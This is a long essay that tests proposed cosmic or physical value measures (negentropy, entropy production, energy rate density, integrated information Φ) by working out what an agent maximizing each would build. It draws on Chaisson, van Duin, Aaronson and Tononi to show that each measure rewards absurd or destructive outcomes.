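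Putting out a star is physically possible. Its hydrogen burns only because the star's own weight squeezes and heats it, so an agent could lift the gas off and store it in cold balls the size of Jupiter. For the Sun, this would take about as much energy as it radiates in 30 million years. The Sun has enough fuel for roughly another 5 billion years, so the agent would save many times more energy than it used.

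The best outcome under the cosmic rule is therefore a frozen universe, full of cold hydrogen in clumps too small to become stars. The agent would also do as little work as possible. Weber noted that converting energy without waste would be infinitely slow, and leaving the energy unconverted also avoids waste.

Someone who wanted as many good lives as possible might also put out unused stars to save the fuel, but would later use it to support those lives. An agent that values negentropy for its own sake has no reason ever to use the fuel, since any use reduces negentropy.

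The three canons offer less protection than they seem to. Nothing in them clearly protects uninhabited stars. Under the first canon, agents should avoid acts that increase another species' entropy, but freezing someone lowers that person's entropy. If the words have their physical meaning, freezing people might even follow from the third canon, which recommends increasing the order of other species. Freitas plainly did not want this, and describes the mission of life as building "the maximum complexity into the mass-energy available". But then the theory depends on complexity, and someone has to specify which measure of it Freitas means.

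### Order in one place

Lindsay and Wiener avoid the frozen universe by asking only for local order. This is achievable because entropy can fall in one place while rising more elsewhere. Lindsay's own comparison with a refrigerator suggests that a refrigerator would score well by this standard.

Freezing a liter of tap water in a home freezer lowers its entropy by about 1,700 J/K, or 1.7 × 10²⁶ bits. Putting 1,000 jumbled books into alphabetical order removes about 8,500 bits of disorder. On Lindsay's standard, freezing the water is therefore worth as much as sorting 20 billion trillion such collections. A perfect crystal near absolute zero ranks even higher than ice because its entropy is almost zero. Cooling the water in a person's body from its normal temperature to near absolute zero would lower its entropy by about 160,000 J/K, which would count as a large improvement on this standard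 even though it would kill the person.

By definition, a crystal at equilibrium has no negentropy, because its atoms already have as much entropy as their small amount of energy permits. Maximizing negentropy therefore rules out the ice and favors whatever is furthest from equilibrium, which among everyday things means fuel. Seventy kilograms of gasoline, together with the air to burn it, has about 11 million J/K of negentropy, roughly four times as much as a human body. Bennett's vat of nitroglycerine raised the same difficulty for free energy.

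The result also depends on where someone draws the boundary. A freezer lowers the entropy of the ice but raises that of the kitchen by more, so running it counts as reducing entropy only if the kitchen is excluded. Wiener called the enclaves "arbitrary", which seems accurate here, and gave another reason not to treat falling entropy as a mark of life. He observed that if "life" covered everything that locally moves against the rise of entropy, it would include many astronomical phenomena with only "the shadiest resemblance" to living things. For example, a white dwarf, the remnant of a burned-out star, loses entropy for billions of years as it cools and its core slowly freezes into a crystal.

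Lindsay applied the idea of reducing entropy to more than cooling objects. The talk ends by defending rational thought, including science, philosophy, religion and the humanities, against the social disorder of the time. But a logical argument doesn't reduce the same quantity as a refrigerator, which lowers the thermodynamic entropy of its contents. Thinking hard doesn't cool the brain, and a clear lecture may well produce at least as much heat as a confused one.

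### Speeding up the use of free energy

Effective accelerationism draws nearly the opposite lesson from thermodynamics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* starts from the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation", the idea that matter with a steady supply of energy can settle into forms that capture and disperse more of it. The manifesto concludes that the universe favors futures in which matter captures more free energy and can "convert it to more entropy". It explains life, evolution, intelligence and capitalism as versions of this process, and urges people to help accelerate it.

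However, the manifesto states the movement's aim in terms of utility, which is very different from entropy. According to the manifesto, effective accelerationists should follow the "will of the universe" toward greater and smarter civilizations, which find free energy and convert it "to utility at grander and grander scales". A hospital and a warehouse full of electric heaters produce the same amount of entropy if they use the same power and lose the heat at the same temperature, so they are equally good if the aim is entropy. The hospital is presumably better at producing utility, but the second law doesn't explain why.

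The manifesto never defines utility, but its examples are mostly about getting resources and using them to maintain and expand civilization. On Lex Fridman's podcast in December 2023, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who writes as Beff Jezos, also discussed the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much power they use. The scale isn't defined in terms of entropy, but it still doesn't distinguish the hospital from the heaters. Neither does energy flow per gram, another measure that some people connect with progress.

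The physics may not support the claim that the universe favors civilization either. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* accepts England's mathematics but questions how much it can predict. England compares the chances that a system will end up in one of two states, and the comparison depends on four things:

- how close each state is to thermal equilibrium;
- how easily the system could return from each state to its starting point;
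- how much work from outside it disperses, on average, on the way to each state;
- how consistent that amount is from one path to another.

Only the third term directly favors states that disperse more energy, and the others can outweigh it. The essay cites Mercury, which is close enough to the Sun to receive and disperse roughly as much sunlight as Earth, yet has no life. Whether life appears depends on chemistry, which the formula doesn't simplify. England also assumes that an outside source keeps supplying the system with usable energy. The Sun does this for Earth, but nothing is known to do it for the universe as a whole.

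### What an entropy maximizer would make

Suppose, all the same, that the goal is to produce as much entropy as possible. Letting the Sun burn and using its light for industry would be a very poor way to do it. The entropy of a black hole is proportional to the area of its surface, and therefore to the square of its mass:

S = 4πGkM² / ħc

Here M is the mass, G is the gravitational constant, k is the Boltzmann constant from Schrödinger's formula, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. A black hole with the mass of the Sun has an entropy of about 1.5 × 10⁵⁴ J/K.

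| What happens to the Sun | Approximate entropy in J/K |
|---|---|
| It stays as it is now | 10³⁵ |
| It shines for 10 billion years and all the light becomes heat at room temperature | 4 × 10⁴¹ |
| The same light becomes heat at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of empty space | 4 × 10⁴³ |
| All its mass becomes heat at 2.7 kelvin | 7 × 10⁴⁶ |
| It becomes a black hole | 1.5 × 10⁵⁴ |

A black hole with the Sun's mass has more than 30 billion times as much entropy as a civilization could produce by using all the usable energy in the Sun's lifetime output of light. Even a civilization that could turn the Sun's entire mass into heat would fall short by a factor of about 20 million. The Sun is too light to collapse into a black hole on its own, but an agent could drop it into an existing one, which would produce even more entropy. Adding the Sun to a black hole of a million solar masses would produce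 about two million times as much entropy as turning it into a separate black hole, because a black hole's entropy is proportional to the square of its mass.

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* compares black holes with bacteria, which are good at turning free energy into copies of themselves. If bacteria could double every 20 minutes without limit, they would need 223 generations, or about three days, to produce as much entropy as all the stars contain. By then they would weigh about as much as all the ordinary matter in the observable universe. Yet throwing their food into any realistic black hole would have produced more entropy than feeding it to them, however long they multiplied.

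An entropy maximizer would therefore gather stars, planets and people and drop them into the largest black holes it could reach. It would need intelligence to organize this, but only until it had finished. If the score is entropy produced per second, the agent should drop the matter in as fast as possible, and a slow, flourishing civilization would be an obstacle.

### Replies

Defenders of the manifesto could say that it never recommends entropy as such. Its stated aim is greater and smarter civilizations, and a universe of black holes contains none. On this reading, entropy production is a side effect that shows a civilization is growing. This reading is reasonable and answers the objection about black holes. But thermodynamics then gives little support for the manifesto's aim, since the second law applies equally to smart and stupid ways of producing entropy.

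The manifesto also responds to fears of a future of unconscious machines by arguing that "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones, because consciousness comes with higher forms of intelligence and gives an evolutionary advantage. If this is true, competition might fill the universe with beings whose lives could matter, whether or not anyone aims at that. But this is a prediction about which minds will win, and England's formula has no term for consciousness. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* points out that the best self-replicator could equally be a mindless machine that makes paperclips.

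Wiener's defense of local order is more modest and therefore stronger. Wiener argued that whether the second law is depressing depends on how much importance we give to the universe at large and how much to the islands of order in it. People live on one such island, so it makes sense for them to care more about it than about empty space. They may "succeed in framing" their values so that life counts as all-important even though it won't last. This attitude is attractive, and it doesn't require believing that entropy is bad in itself. Someone who cares about living things has good reason to fight the kinds of disorder that kill them, but no reason to mind the entropy of a distant star.

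Ostwald's rule also holds in this weaker form. Nearly everything people care about takes free energy, so wasting it leaves less for everything else. But avoiding waste doesn't determine whose purposes count. Ostwald held that living things try to secure the longest possible life for themselves, with the species considered as a whole. Weber asked where the concern for the species came from, since a ratio of useful energy to raw energy could not imply any duty toward it.

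### Opposite duties from one law

By 1970, scientists were already deriving competing duties from natural science. At the symposium where Lindsay presented the thermodynamic imperative, the biochemist Van Rensselaer Potter replied with a "survival imperative", which held that a system needs some disorder to survive. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, in *From Thermodynamics to Values*, doubted that this improved on the old debate between order and change in human affairs. One speaker at the symposium had described schooling, farming and monogamy as "variety" in the life of the Iroquois, and Csikszentmihalyi asked whether their opposites would then count as order. The speakers could not answer this from physics, because they had chosen the labels themselves.

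Freitas and an entropy maximizer disagree even more sharply. Freitas's rule implies that agents should keep hydrogen from burning and matter from falling into black holes, while an entropy maximizer would want both to happen as soon as possible. They both accept the second law, which describes the direction in which entropy changes but not whether people should resist, hasten or ignore that change.

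The manifesto tries to settle the question by appealing to what the universe wants. Csikszentmihalyi had warned that arguments about values that rely on "energy" and "entropy" can be just as metaphysical as those that rely on "the will of God". *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* adds that people don't usually take nature's tendencies as instructions, or they would have accepted high infant mortality. And if people have to choose whether to follow the universe's preference, it can't be very strong, since they have no such choice about gravity.

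## Maximizing energy rate density

Energy rate density is the energy that flows through a system each second, divided by the system's mass. Unlike entropy production, it does not increase with size alone, so two identical lamps together have the same value as one. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson has argued for decades that it measures complexity. The idea has had the most influence in big history, the study of the universe's history from the Big Bang to human society.

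*Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver* (Chaisson, 2011) gives energy rate density in ergs per second per gram (erg/s/g). An erg is a ten-millionth of a joule, so 10,000 erg/s/g equals 1 watt per kilogram (W/kg).

| System | Approximate time of origin | erg/s/g | W/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 12 billion years ago | 0.5 | 0.00005 |
| Sun | 5 billion years ago | 2 | 0.0002 |
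| Plants | 3 billion years ago | 900 | 0.09 |
| Animals | 500 million years ago | 40,000 | 4 |
| Human society | Present | 500,000 | 50 |

The Sun gives off about 4 × 10³³ ergs per second and has a mass of about 2 × 10³³ grams, so its energy rate density is about 2 erg/s/g. Chaisson (2015), in *Energy Flows in Low-entropy Complex Systems*, does the same calculation for a person. An adult who eats 2,800 kilocalories a day uses about 136 watts, which for a 65-kilogram body is about 2 W/kg, or 20,000 erg/s/g. This is about 10,000 times the Sun's energy rate density.

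Chaisson prefers energy to entropy or information because scientists can measure it and agree on its units. Counting genes, for example, would rank an apple, with about 57,000, above a human, with about 22,300. Total energy would not work either, because any star handles far more than anything alive. Dividing by mass ranks the Sun below a flower and puts galaxies, leaves and aircraft on a common scale.

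The values also tend to rise with time. The Sun had about 1 erg/s/g when it formed and will reach about 120 as a red giant, when its interior will have more distinct layers. In human history, the value rose from about 40,000 for hunter-gatherers to 100,000 for early farmers and 2 million for the United States today.

Energy rate density has the advantage of being easy to measure, unlike logical depth, which nobody can compute for something like a symphony. Anyone with a power meter and a scale can find the energy rate density of a toaster by dividing its power by its mass.

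### Whether anyone treats it as a value

Chaisson offers energy rate density as a measure of complexity and does not say that more of it is better. Chaisson (2014), in *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, finds no purpose or direction in cosmic evolution. Each kind of system also has an optimum energy range, because too little energy starves it and too much destroys it.

Chaisson comes closer to giving advice in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014), where he suggests that rising energy use per person may be a "cultural imperative" if the human species is to survive. He also says that people should not halt the growth of machines, given the natural rise of the curve. This turns a trend into a recommendation, much as the effective accelerationist manifesto does.

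But the imperative is a means to survival, and Chaisson limits it. If the world's use of nonrenewable energy kept growing by 2% a year, waste heat alone would warm the Earth by 3 °C in about 280 years, even if people captured all their greenhouse gases. Chaisson therefore recommends solar power, which uses energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway.

Nobody seems to have built an ethics on maximizing energy rate density. The idea is still worth testing, because anyone who equates progress with complexity, and complexity with energy rate density, is very close to proposing it.

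### What scores higher than a person

The chemist van Duin (2024), in *What can we learn from a master plot of energy rate*, collected power and mass figures for systems ranging from a single protein to the observable universe. Many of these systems have a higher energy rate density than people do.

| System | W/kg | erg/s/g |
|---|---|---|
| Man aged 20 | 2.2 | 22,000 |
| Human brain | 11 | 110,000 |
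| Human heart | 32 | 320,000 |
| Hunting bat in flight | 160 to 200 | about 2 million |
| Modern car at full power | up to 250 | 2.5 million |
| *E. coli* bacteria growing at top speed | 5,800 | 58 million |
| Intel Core i7 chip without its packaging | 610,000 | 6.1 billion |

Even Usain Bolt reached about 33 W/kg in a 100-meter sprint, far less than the bat. The heart's energy rate density is nearly three times the brain's, although the brain does the thinking. Playing chess hardly raises a person's energy use above resting level.

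The value also falls over a human life. Van Duin puts it at 3.1 W/kg at birth, 2.2 at age 20 and 1.7 at about 65. Most people would say a person becomes more complex between birth and adulthood, as they develop language, skills and relationships.

The physician Solis (2023), in *Reexamining “Free Energy Rate Density” as a Complexity Metric*, focuses on Chaisson's 2001 book *Cosmic Evolution*, which gave a Pentium II chip an energy rate density of 10¹¹ erg/s/g and the human brain 150,000 erg/s/g. Chaisson concluded that the chip was more complex, though not more sentient. Solis replies that the brain has roughly 86 to 100 billion neurons and perhaps 100 trillion connections. Solis also calls the argument circular because Chaisson doesn't check the measure against any other, so the chip counts as more complex only if one already assumes that energy rate density is complexity.

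Energy rate density depends heavily on which mass is counted. Including the packaging lowers the Core i7's value from 610,000 to 26,000 W/kg. Chaisson's figure for human society counts only the mass of the people. Van Duin adds the buildings, roads and machines, about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms in all, because society could not use so much energy without them. This lowers society's value to 0.017 W/kg and moves it from the top of Chaisson's table to below plants. By this count, the value has fallen from 0.043 W/kg in 1900.

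### The ceiling for stable systems

In van Duin's plot of power against mass, stable systems lie below a line at about 100,000 W/kg, or a billion erg/s/g. Dynamite, nuclear bombs and many supernovae lie above it. Van Duin estimates 10¹⁸ W/kg for the Hiroshima bomb.

Heat is probably the main reason energy rate density has a ceiling. Every use of energy produces some heat, and a system that can't get rid of it fast enough will melt, burn or burst. At the same energy rate density, an object twice as wide produces about eight times as much heat but has only four times as much surface to lose it from, so small objects can sustain higher densities than large ones. The ceiling is approximate. Living things stay below about 10,000 W/kg, while a few machine parts, such as the Core i7 chip and a fuel pump from the space shuttle, exceed 100,000 W/kg.

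### The highest scorer

The densities of separate objects do not add up, so what an agent should build depends on how it combines them. If only the highest density counts, one tiny device is enough. If the agent averages over all existing matter, it can raise the average by removing anything below it. For example, a kilogram of devices running at 100,000 W/kg and a 70-kilogram person using 140 watts together average about 1,400 W/kg. Removing the person raises the average to 100,000 W/kg.

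The devices don't have to compute anything. The tungsten filament of an old 60-watt light bulb weighs about 20 milligrams, so it runs at about 3 million W/kg. That is thirty times van Duin's approximate ceiling, yet the filament lasts about a thousand hours. A thinner wire at the same temperature would score higher, because it has more surface per gram to radiate heat. The agent could keep making the wire thinner until it broke or evaporated too quickly.

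The best stable arrangement is therefore something like a tangle of very fine glowing wires. At the light bulb's rate, all the sunlight the Earth absorbs would power only about 40 million tonnes of wire, roughly a tenth of the mass of all living people. The agent would have no reason to keep any people alive.

An agent that did not care about stability would build bombs. Averaging the score over time might not prevent this. The Soviet Tsar Bomba, the most powerful bomb ever tested, weighed 27 tonnes and released about 2 × 10¹⁷ joules. Even averaged over a year, that is about 250,000 W/kg.

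### Efficient machines and finished paintings

A 60-watt incandescent bulb that weighs 30 grams scores 2,000 W/kg. An equally bright LED bulb might use 9 watts and weigh 60 grams, for a score of 150 W/kg. The LED took far more science to invent, but it scores less than a tenth as much because it wastes less energy.

Chaisson's figures for computers show the same problem. ENIAC, a room-sized machine of the 1940s, scores 64,000 erg/s/g, the Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s scores 320,000, and a MacBook laptop scores 280,000. Chaisson says the laptop virtually equals the early supercomputers in capability and speed, yet it scores slightly lower than the Cray and only about four times as high as ENIAC. Halving the laptop's power use without changing anything else would halve its score.

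Chaisson points out that greater efficiency often leads people to use more energy overall. Fuel-efficient cars cost less to run, for example, so people drive them more. This may keep society's total energy use rising, but a wasteful car still has a higher energy rate density than an efficient one of the same weight.

The theory concerns free energy, but Chaisson's figures usually include energy wasted as heat. Solis notes that an efficient system can therefore look less complex than it is. Counting only useful energy would help, but someone would have to decide what it is useful for. Weber's objection to Ostwald also applies here, since the purposes come from people, not from the measurement.

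A painting, a closed book and a parked car with everything switched off have no energy flowing through them to maintain their structure, so they score zero and Chaisson leaves them out of the comparison. Van Duin finds it odd to call a running car complex but exclude the same car once it is parked. Van Duin would count parked cars as simple examples of complex systems, because their structure stores matter, energy and information.

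Leaving paintings out may be reasonable in a history of active systems, but it gives a maximizer no reason to preserve them. A one-kilogram canvas that burns in ten minutes releases perhaps 15 million joules, an average of 25,000 W/kg. During the fire it scores about 10,000 times as high as a living person. Counting the whole museum as the system, with its lighting and air conditioning, would not give a maximizer a reason to keep the paintings either, because the museum would score just as high with blank canvases of the same weight.

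### Why outliers matter more to a maximizer

Chaisson accepts that some systems don't fit the pattern, but argues that exceptions are inevitable in a varied universe, that evolution needs variation, and that the overall upward trend is more informative than the exact values. In the 2001 book, Chaisson also tries to explain some of the exceptions. The soil bacterium *Azotobacter*, for example, can reach 10⁷ erg/s/g, about a hundred times as much as a person on a bicycle, but it turns into a dormant spore when food runs out. Solis answers that *E. coli* does not form spores and still reaches 10⁶ erg/s/g.

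Chaisson's reply is reasonable for a historian. Someone who wants to know whether energy use per gram has generally risen can plot many systems and look at the trend, and a few bacteria and computer chips far above the line will not change its direction. A maximizer, however, seeks out the exceptions. If a measure ranks 999 systems sensibly but puts a glowing wire above them all, the historian's graph is still nearly right, but an agent maximizing that measure will make only glowing wires.

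The trend also depends on which systems the historian chooses. Chaisson openly limits the 2011 analysis to systems that helped to bring about life on Earth. As van Duin points out, these were not the systems with the highest energy rate density in each period. One very bright type of star reaches 2.5 W/kg, which is more than 10,000 times the Sun's value and slightly more than a person's. Such stars burn out within a few million years, probably much too soon for complex life to evolve around them. An agent that chose by energy rate density would have picked one of these stars over the Sun, and later bacteria over people.

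A defender could give up maximizing and recommend Chaisson's optimum ranges instead, so that every system gets enough energy to keep going but not so much that it breaks. This is sensible advice for maintaining a system one already wants to keep. But the optimum energy rate density for a light bulb's filament is more than a million times that for a human body, and the advice gives no basis for deciding which of the two is worth keeping.

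## Maximizing integrated information

Nothing can go well or badly for a glowing wire, a black hole or a table of puzzle answers, because they have no point of view. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi designed integrated information, written Φ (phi), to measure consciousness. If it does, anything with a high Φ has a point of view. Most people think that experiences matter for their own sake, so there is a better case for increasing Φ than for increasing energy flow or program length.

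Tononi proposed integrated information theory (IIT) in 2004 and has revised it several times with colleagues. Roughly, a system has integrated information if its present state gives information about its past and future that its parts, taken separately, do not.

### From experience to a formula

In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) begin with axioms, which are features they think every conceivable experience must have. They then turn each axiom into a requirement for the physical system behind the experience.

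| Axiom | Claim about experience | Requirement for the system |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | There is an experience | Its units can affect things and be affected |
| Intrinsicality | It exists for itself | Its units affect one another |
| Information | It is this particular experience | Its present state picks out one past state and one future state |
| Integration | It is a single whole | Cutting the system into parts weakens its effect on itself |
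| Exclusion | It has definite borders | Of all overlapping sets of units, only the one that is hardest to cut counts |
| Composition | It has structure | Groups of units have their own causes and effects, which overlap |

The theory then calculates two numbers. Small phi, φₛ, measures how irreducible a system is to its parts, and the theory uses it to identify which set of units is conscious. Big phi, Φ, adds up the causes, effects and overlaps inside that set to give the amount of consciousness.

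The step from the axioms to the requirements is what Albantakis and colleagues call an "inference to a good explanation", not a proof. Aaronson has objected that the axioms do not lead to one formula, since the formula has kept changing between versions.

### Scoring a ring of six switches

The published version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* includes a ring of six switches, one on and five off. At each step, every switch copies the one before it, correctly with a probability of 0.982. The score φₛ comes from cutting the ring:

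1. **Find the likeliest next state.** In this state every switch has copied correctly, which has a probability of 0.982⁶, or about 0.897.
2. **Cut the ring into halves.** This severs two wires, and the theory replaces the signal in each with a coin flip. The switches at the ends of those wires now reach the predicted state only half the time, so the probability of the whole state falls to 0.982⁴ × 0.5², or about 0.2325.
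3. **Calculate the loss.** The formula is 0.897 × log₂(0.897/0.2325), which gives about 1.75. (The published figure is 1.74.)
4. **Compare other cuts.** To find the weakest link, the theory divides each loss by the number of connections that could have run between the parts. Two halves could have had 18 connections, so the ratio is about 0.10. Splitting off a single switch loses the same 1.75, but only 10 connections were possible, so the ratio is 0.17. The cut into halves has the lowest ratio, and φₛ is therefore 1.75. (Cutting just one of the two wires has the same ratio, and in a tie the theory takes the larger loss.)
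5. **Compare other sets of switches.** A stretch of the ring has a φₛ of zero, because its last switch cannot affect its first. Only the whole ring counts as conscious.

The same calculation for the ring's past gives the same result; if it didn't, the lower number would count.

Each switch has a cause in the switch before it and an effect on the switch after it, and contributes 0.982 × log₂(0.982/0.5), or about 0.956, to Φ. Larger groups add nothing, since they do only what their members do separately. Six pairs of switches have a cause or effect in common, but in two of these pairs the switches specify opposite states for the shared switch. Each of the other four pairs adds half of 0.956. The total is 6 × 0.956 + 4 × 0.478, or 7.65.

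Another six-unit network in the same paper, a lattice, has varied cross-connections. Twenty-seven groups of its units have causes and effects of their own, and these overlap in more than 1.5 million ways. The lattice's Φ is 11,452, about 1,500 times the ring's.

### Aaronson's counterexample

*Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (Aaronson, 2014) describes systems that have an enormous Φ and do almost nothing. It uses an earlier version of the measure, which divides a system into parts A and B, feeds random inputs to A while holding B's inputs fixed, and measures how unpredictable B's outputs become. The same is then done in the other direction, and the results are added. Φ is this sum for the division where it is smallest after adjusting for the size of the smaller part.

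Aaronson's system takes a list of n numbers, treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial and calculates the polynomial's value at n points. The list 4, 1, 2, for example, becomes 4 + x + 2x², which has the values 7, 14 and 25 at x = 1, 2 and 3. The system keeps only the remainders after division by a large prime. Every group of outputs then depends as strongly as possible on every group of inputs, so the system can't be cut into parts that are only weakly connected.

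In fact all the cuts tied, and the definition at the time did not say which one to use. Aaronson got around this by having the system calculate only half of the values, each of them twice. This made the system less integrated but gave it a definite score:

Φ = (n/2) log₂ p

The system's Φ is half of all the information it can hold. With about 10¹⁴ numbers, which Aaronson thought existing computers could handle, Φ would exceed any plausible upper limit on a human brain's Φ. DVD players use the same kind of calculation to correct reading errors, and nobody thinks they are conscious.

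Aaronson argued that a real machine would not need to connect every output directly to every input to have a high Φ. In an expander network, each logic gate has as few as three wires, but any group of gates connects to a larger group on the other side. The gates can all be one simple type, such as XOR, which turns on when its two inputs differ. Aaronson did not calculate Φ for such a network but was confident that someone could design one with a very high score.

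### Tononi's blank wall

Tononi replied with a 14-page essay, which Aaronson quotes and discusses in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepted that the expander network would be conscious and added that a flat square grid of XOR gates would be too. On the older measure, the grid's Φ grows with the square root of the number of gates, while the Φ of a single line of gates stays small however long the line is.

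To make this believable, Tononi asks the reader to look at a blank wall. The experience seems empty, but the viewer is aware of countless locations and their relations, such as left or right, above or below, and near or far. Some physical mechanism must specify all these relations, and a grid has the right causal structure to do so, even when its gates are off. An idle gate still counts in the theory as long as it could switch. In one network of five units, Φ is 22.26. Turning a unit off lowers Φ only somewhat, but fixing it so that it can't turn on lowers Φ to 3.35.

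Aaronson replied that looking at a rope is also a structured experience, with points to the left, to the right and in between, yet the theory denies consciousness to a line of gates. Tononi had also argued that science often overturns common sense, as when people learned that the Earth goes around the Sun. Aaronson responded by comparing the theory to a thermometer that shows boiling water as colder than ice. Nobody would accept this as a discovery about heat, because "hotter" means whatever boiling water is compared with ice. Similarly, people use "conscious" for something that they have and a DVD player lacks.

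The cerebellum is a harder case for Tononi. It has about 69 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cerebral cortex, but people who lose it remain conscious. Tononi counts this in the theory's favor because the cerebellum's wiring is poorly integrated. But Aaronson asks how anyone knows that the cerebellum has no separate consciousness of its own. If we reject that idea because it is very implausible, we should reject the idea of a conscious grid for the same reason.

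### One enormous grid

How fast Φ can grow matters more to a maximizer than who is right about the grid. In *Upper bounds for integrated information*, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024) studied how high Φ can go in the current version of the theory. Any group of units may have its own cause and effect, and any collection of those groups may overlap, so the number of possible contributions to Φ grows very rapidly with the number of units.

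| Units | Most groups that can contribute | Most overlaps that can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 127 |
| 6 | 63 | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9 × 10³⁰⁷ |

No system gets the largest possible contribution from every group of units, because groups that share units limit one another's contributions. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi find that dense, grid-like networks are the best candidates for very high scores, and that randomly wired networks can't match them.

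Going from 10 units to 11 multiplies the largest possible number of overlaps by more than 10³⁰⁰. If the highest achievable Φ grows at anything like this rate, one grid with an extra unit would have more Φ than all the slightly smaller grids the universe could hold combined. An agent that added up Φ would then put everything it could into a single grid instead of making many minds. It would also have little use for people. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi expect the back of the human cortex to have a gigantic Φ because it is a dense lattice, but an artificial grid could have more units than a skull can hold neurons.

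The agent might end every individual's experience without killing anyone in the ordinary sense. Under the exclusion axiom, overlapping systems cannot all be conscious. Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* concludes that if people communicated so intensely that the group became more integrated than its members, the group would be conscious and its members would become unconscious "zombies". Connecting everyone's brains tightly enough could have this effect while raising the score.

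An agent maximizing integrated information would give almost no weight to digital people, whatever they did or said. The published version of IIT 4.0 compares three small circuits that count coins in the same way. Because they are wired differently, one has a Φ of 21.01, another has 3.64, and the third splits into three separate systems with low scores. The paper concludes that an ordinary computer could imitate everything a conscious human does without experiencing anything similar. If this is wrong, an agent that followed the theory could delete billions of conscious digital people to make room for its grid.

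### Pleasant, painful or blank

If the theory is true, the giant grid has an experience, which no one can claim of the highest scorers on the other measures. But Φ does not determine what that experience is like, because in the theory the quality of an experience depends on the whole pattern of causes, effects and overlaps, and Φ is only their sum.

Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, argue that an idle grid of any size would experience only an empty, unchanging space, with no sense of time. They think critics wrongly equate a high Φ with a rich consciousness, and they suggest also measuring how varied an experience is and how much it changes. The idle grid scores close to zero on those measures. This is a reasonable defense of the theory, but it counts against maximizing Φ, because it implies that a system can have a high Φ and an almost empty experience.

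The agent would also have a reason to keep the grid idle, or at least unchanging. Φ depends on a system's present state, and Zaeemzadeh and Tononi note that a system designed for the highest score in one state may score lower in another. An agent that found the best state would try to hold the grid there, since thinking or noticing something new would change the state and probably lower the score.

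The published version of IIT 4.0 describes the experience of an inactive system more favorably, as possibly a feeling of "pure presence". Some people who meditate value states of this kind, so the grid might contain something good, though it might also contain pain. Albantakis and colleagues do not include mood or emotion among the essential properties of experience, because people can have experiences without them. Proponents have so far offered accounts of how space and the flow of time feel, and are working on others, such as color. Barrett and colleagues find it hard to see how the theory could capture the capacity for suffering.

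An agent that maximized Φ would choose agony with a Φ of 101 over contentment with a Φ of 100. Few people would accept torture for slightly more consciousness, though being conscious may be good in itself even when it hurts. It is also unclear what "more" means here. Barrett and colleagues say that nobody has properly defined which aspect of experience Φ captures.

In debates about moral status, critics of the theory worry that it would lead people to grant rights to far too many things, since it implies that nearly all matter has some trace of consciousness. Barrett and colleagues suggest calling these traces "proto-consciousness" and keeping "consciousness" for systems whose experience is at least minimally comparable to a waking human's. This definition would exclude rocks, and perhaps the grid, but Φ alone could not determine which systems meet it, because that depends on the structure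 and content of their experience.

### What experiments have tested

The best-known evidence comes from experiments in which researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain and record the electrical response. In waking people, the response spreads widely and differs from place to place. In deep sleep or under anesthesia, it stays local and uniform. A score based on this difference, the perturbational complexity index, helps doctors assess brain-injured patients who cannot respond. Barrett and colleagues consider this a real success for the idea that consciousness involves both integration and variety. But the results fit other theories too and do not test the formula for Φ.

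*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test of IIT against global neuronal workspace theory. The workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, playing a central part. Supporters of both theories and a neutral group agreed in advance on what would count as passing or failing (*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, 2026). The researchers then used scanners, magnetic sensors and electrodes inside the skull to record brain activity in 256 people.

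Neither theory's central prediction fully held up. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a stimulus disappeared, but the researchers did not find it, although the same sites had responded strongly when the stimulus appeared. IIT predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronized with one another, but they did not. The group declined to call either theory refuted. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, February 2026) sets out plans for further tests in monkeys and mice.

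These experiments can show whether the theory is right about which parts of a brain matter, but they reveal little about grids of logic gates. Some critics think no experiment could reveal more. SelfAwarePatterns' *The unfolding argument* (2019) discusses a paper that argues that theories like IIT are not scientific. The argument relies on the fact, which proponents accept, that for any network with feedback loops, someone could build one without loops that behaves identically. IIT implies that the network without loops would not be conscious, but experimenters have to rely on what subjects say and do, which would be the same for both networks.

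Scientists often apply a theory to cases where they can't check it, and a defender of IIT could fairly do the same if the theory's distinctive claims had passed tests elsewhere, but most of them haven't. Barrett and colleagues distinguish a weak version of IIT, which researchers use to look for signs that accompany consciousness in particular experiments, from a strong version, which identifies consciousness with the theory's quantities everywhere. The existing evidence supports the weak version at least as well as the strong one, but the case for a maximizer that builds grids depends on the strong one.

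### A score that nobody has calculated

No one has computed Φ for any real physical system. Computing it requires checking every way to divide the system into units, group those units and cut the groups. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi say an exact answer is not feasible for realistic systems and hope to find useful estimates instead. Aaronson conjectured that even approximating the earlier version of Φ is NP-hard, which would mean that no fast method is likely to exist.

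According to Barrett and colleagues, Φ is undefined for a brain at the usual levels of description, so more computing time would not help. The formula needs the probability of each next state given only the present one, but a brain's next state also depends on earlier states. The values that researchers report for real brains are therefore proxies, which share some features of Φ but do not approximate it. When researchers compared several proxies on simple models, the same change often raised some and lowered others.

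An agent told to maximize Φ would have to choose a proxy, and different choices could lead it to build different things. If it used the perturbational complexity index, for example, it could build a device that gives off a varied electrical signal after each magnetic pulse, instead of a conscious brain.

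## Maximizing compression progress

Compression progress is the number of bits an observer saves on past data by finding a better way to compress it. It comes only from learning, whereas a grid of logic gates can have an enormous Φ without ever learning anything. Once the observer has fully learned a pattern, that pattern brings no further reward, so an agent can't keep earning reward by observing a crystal or a finished record.

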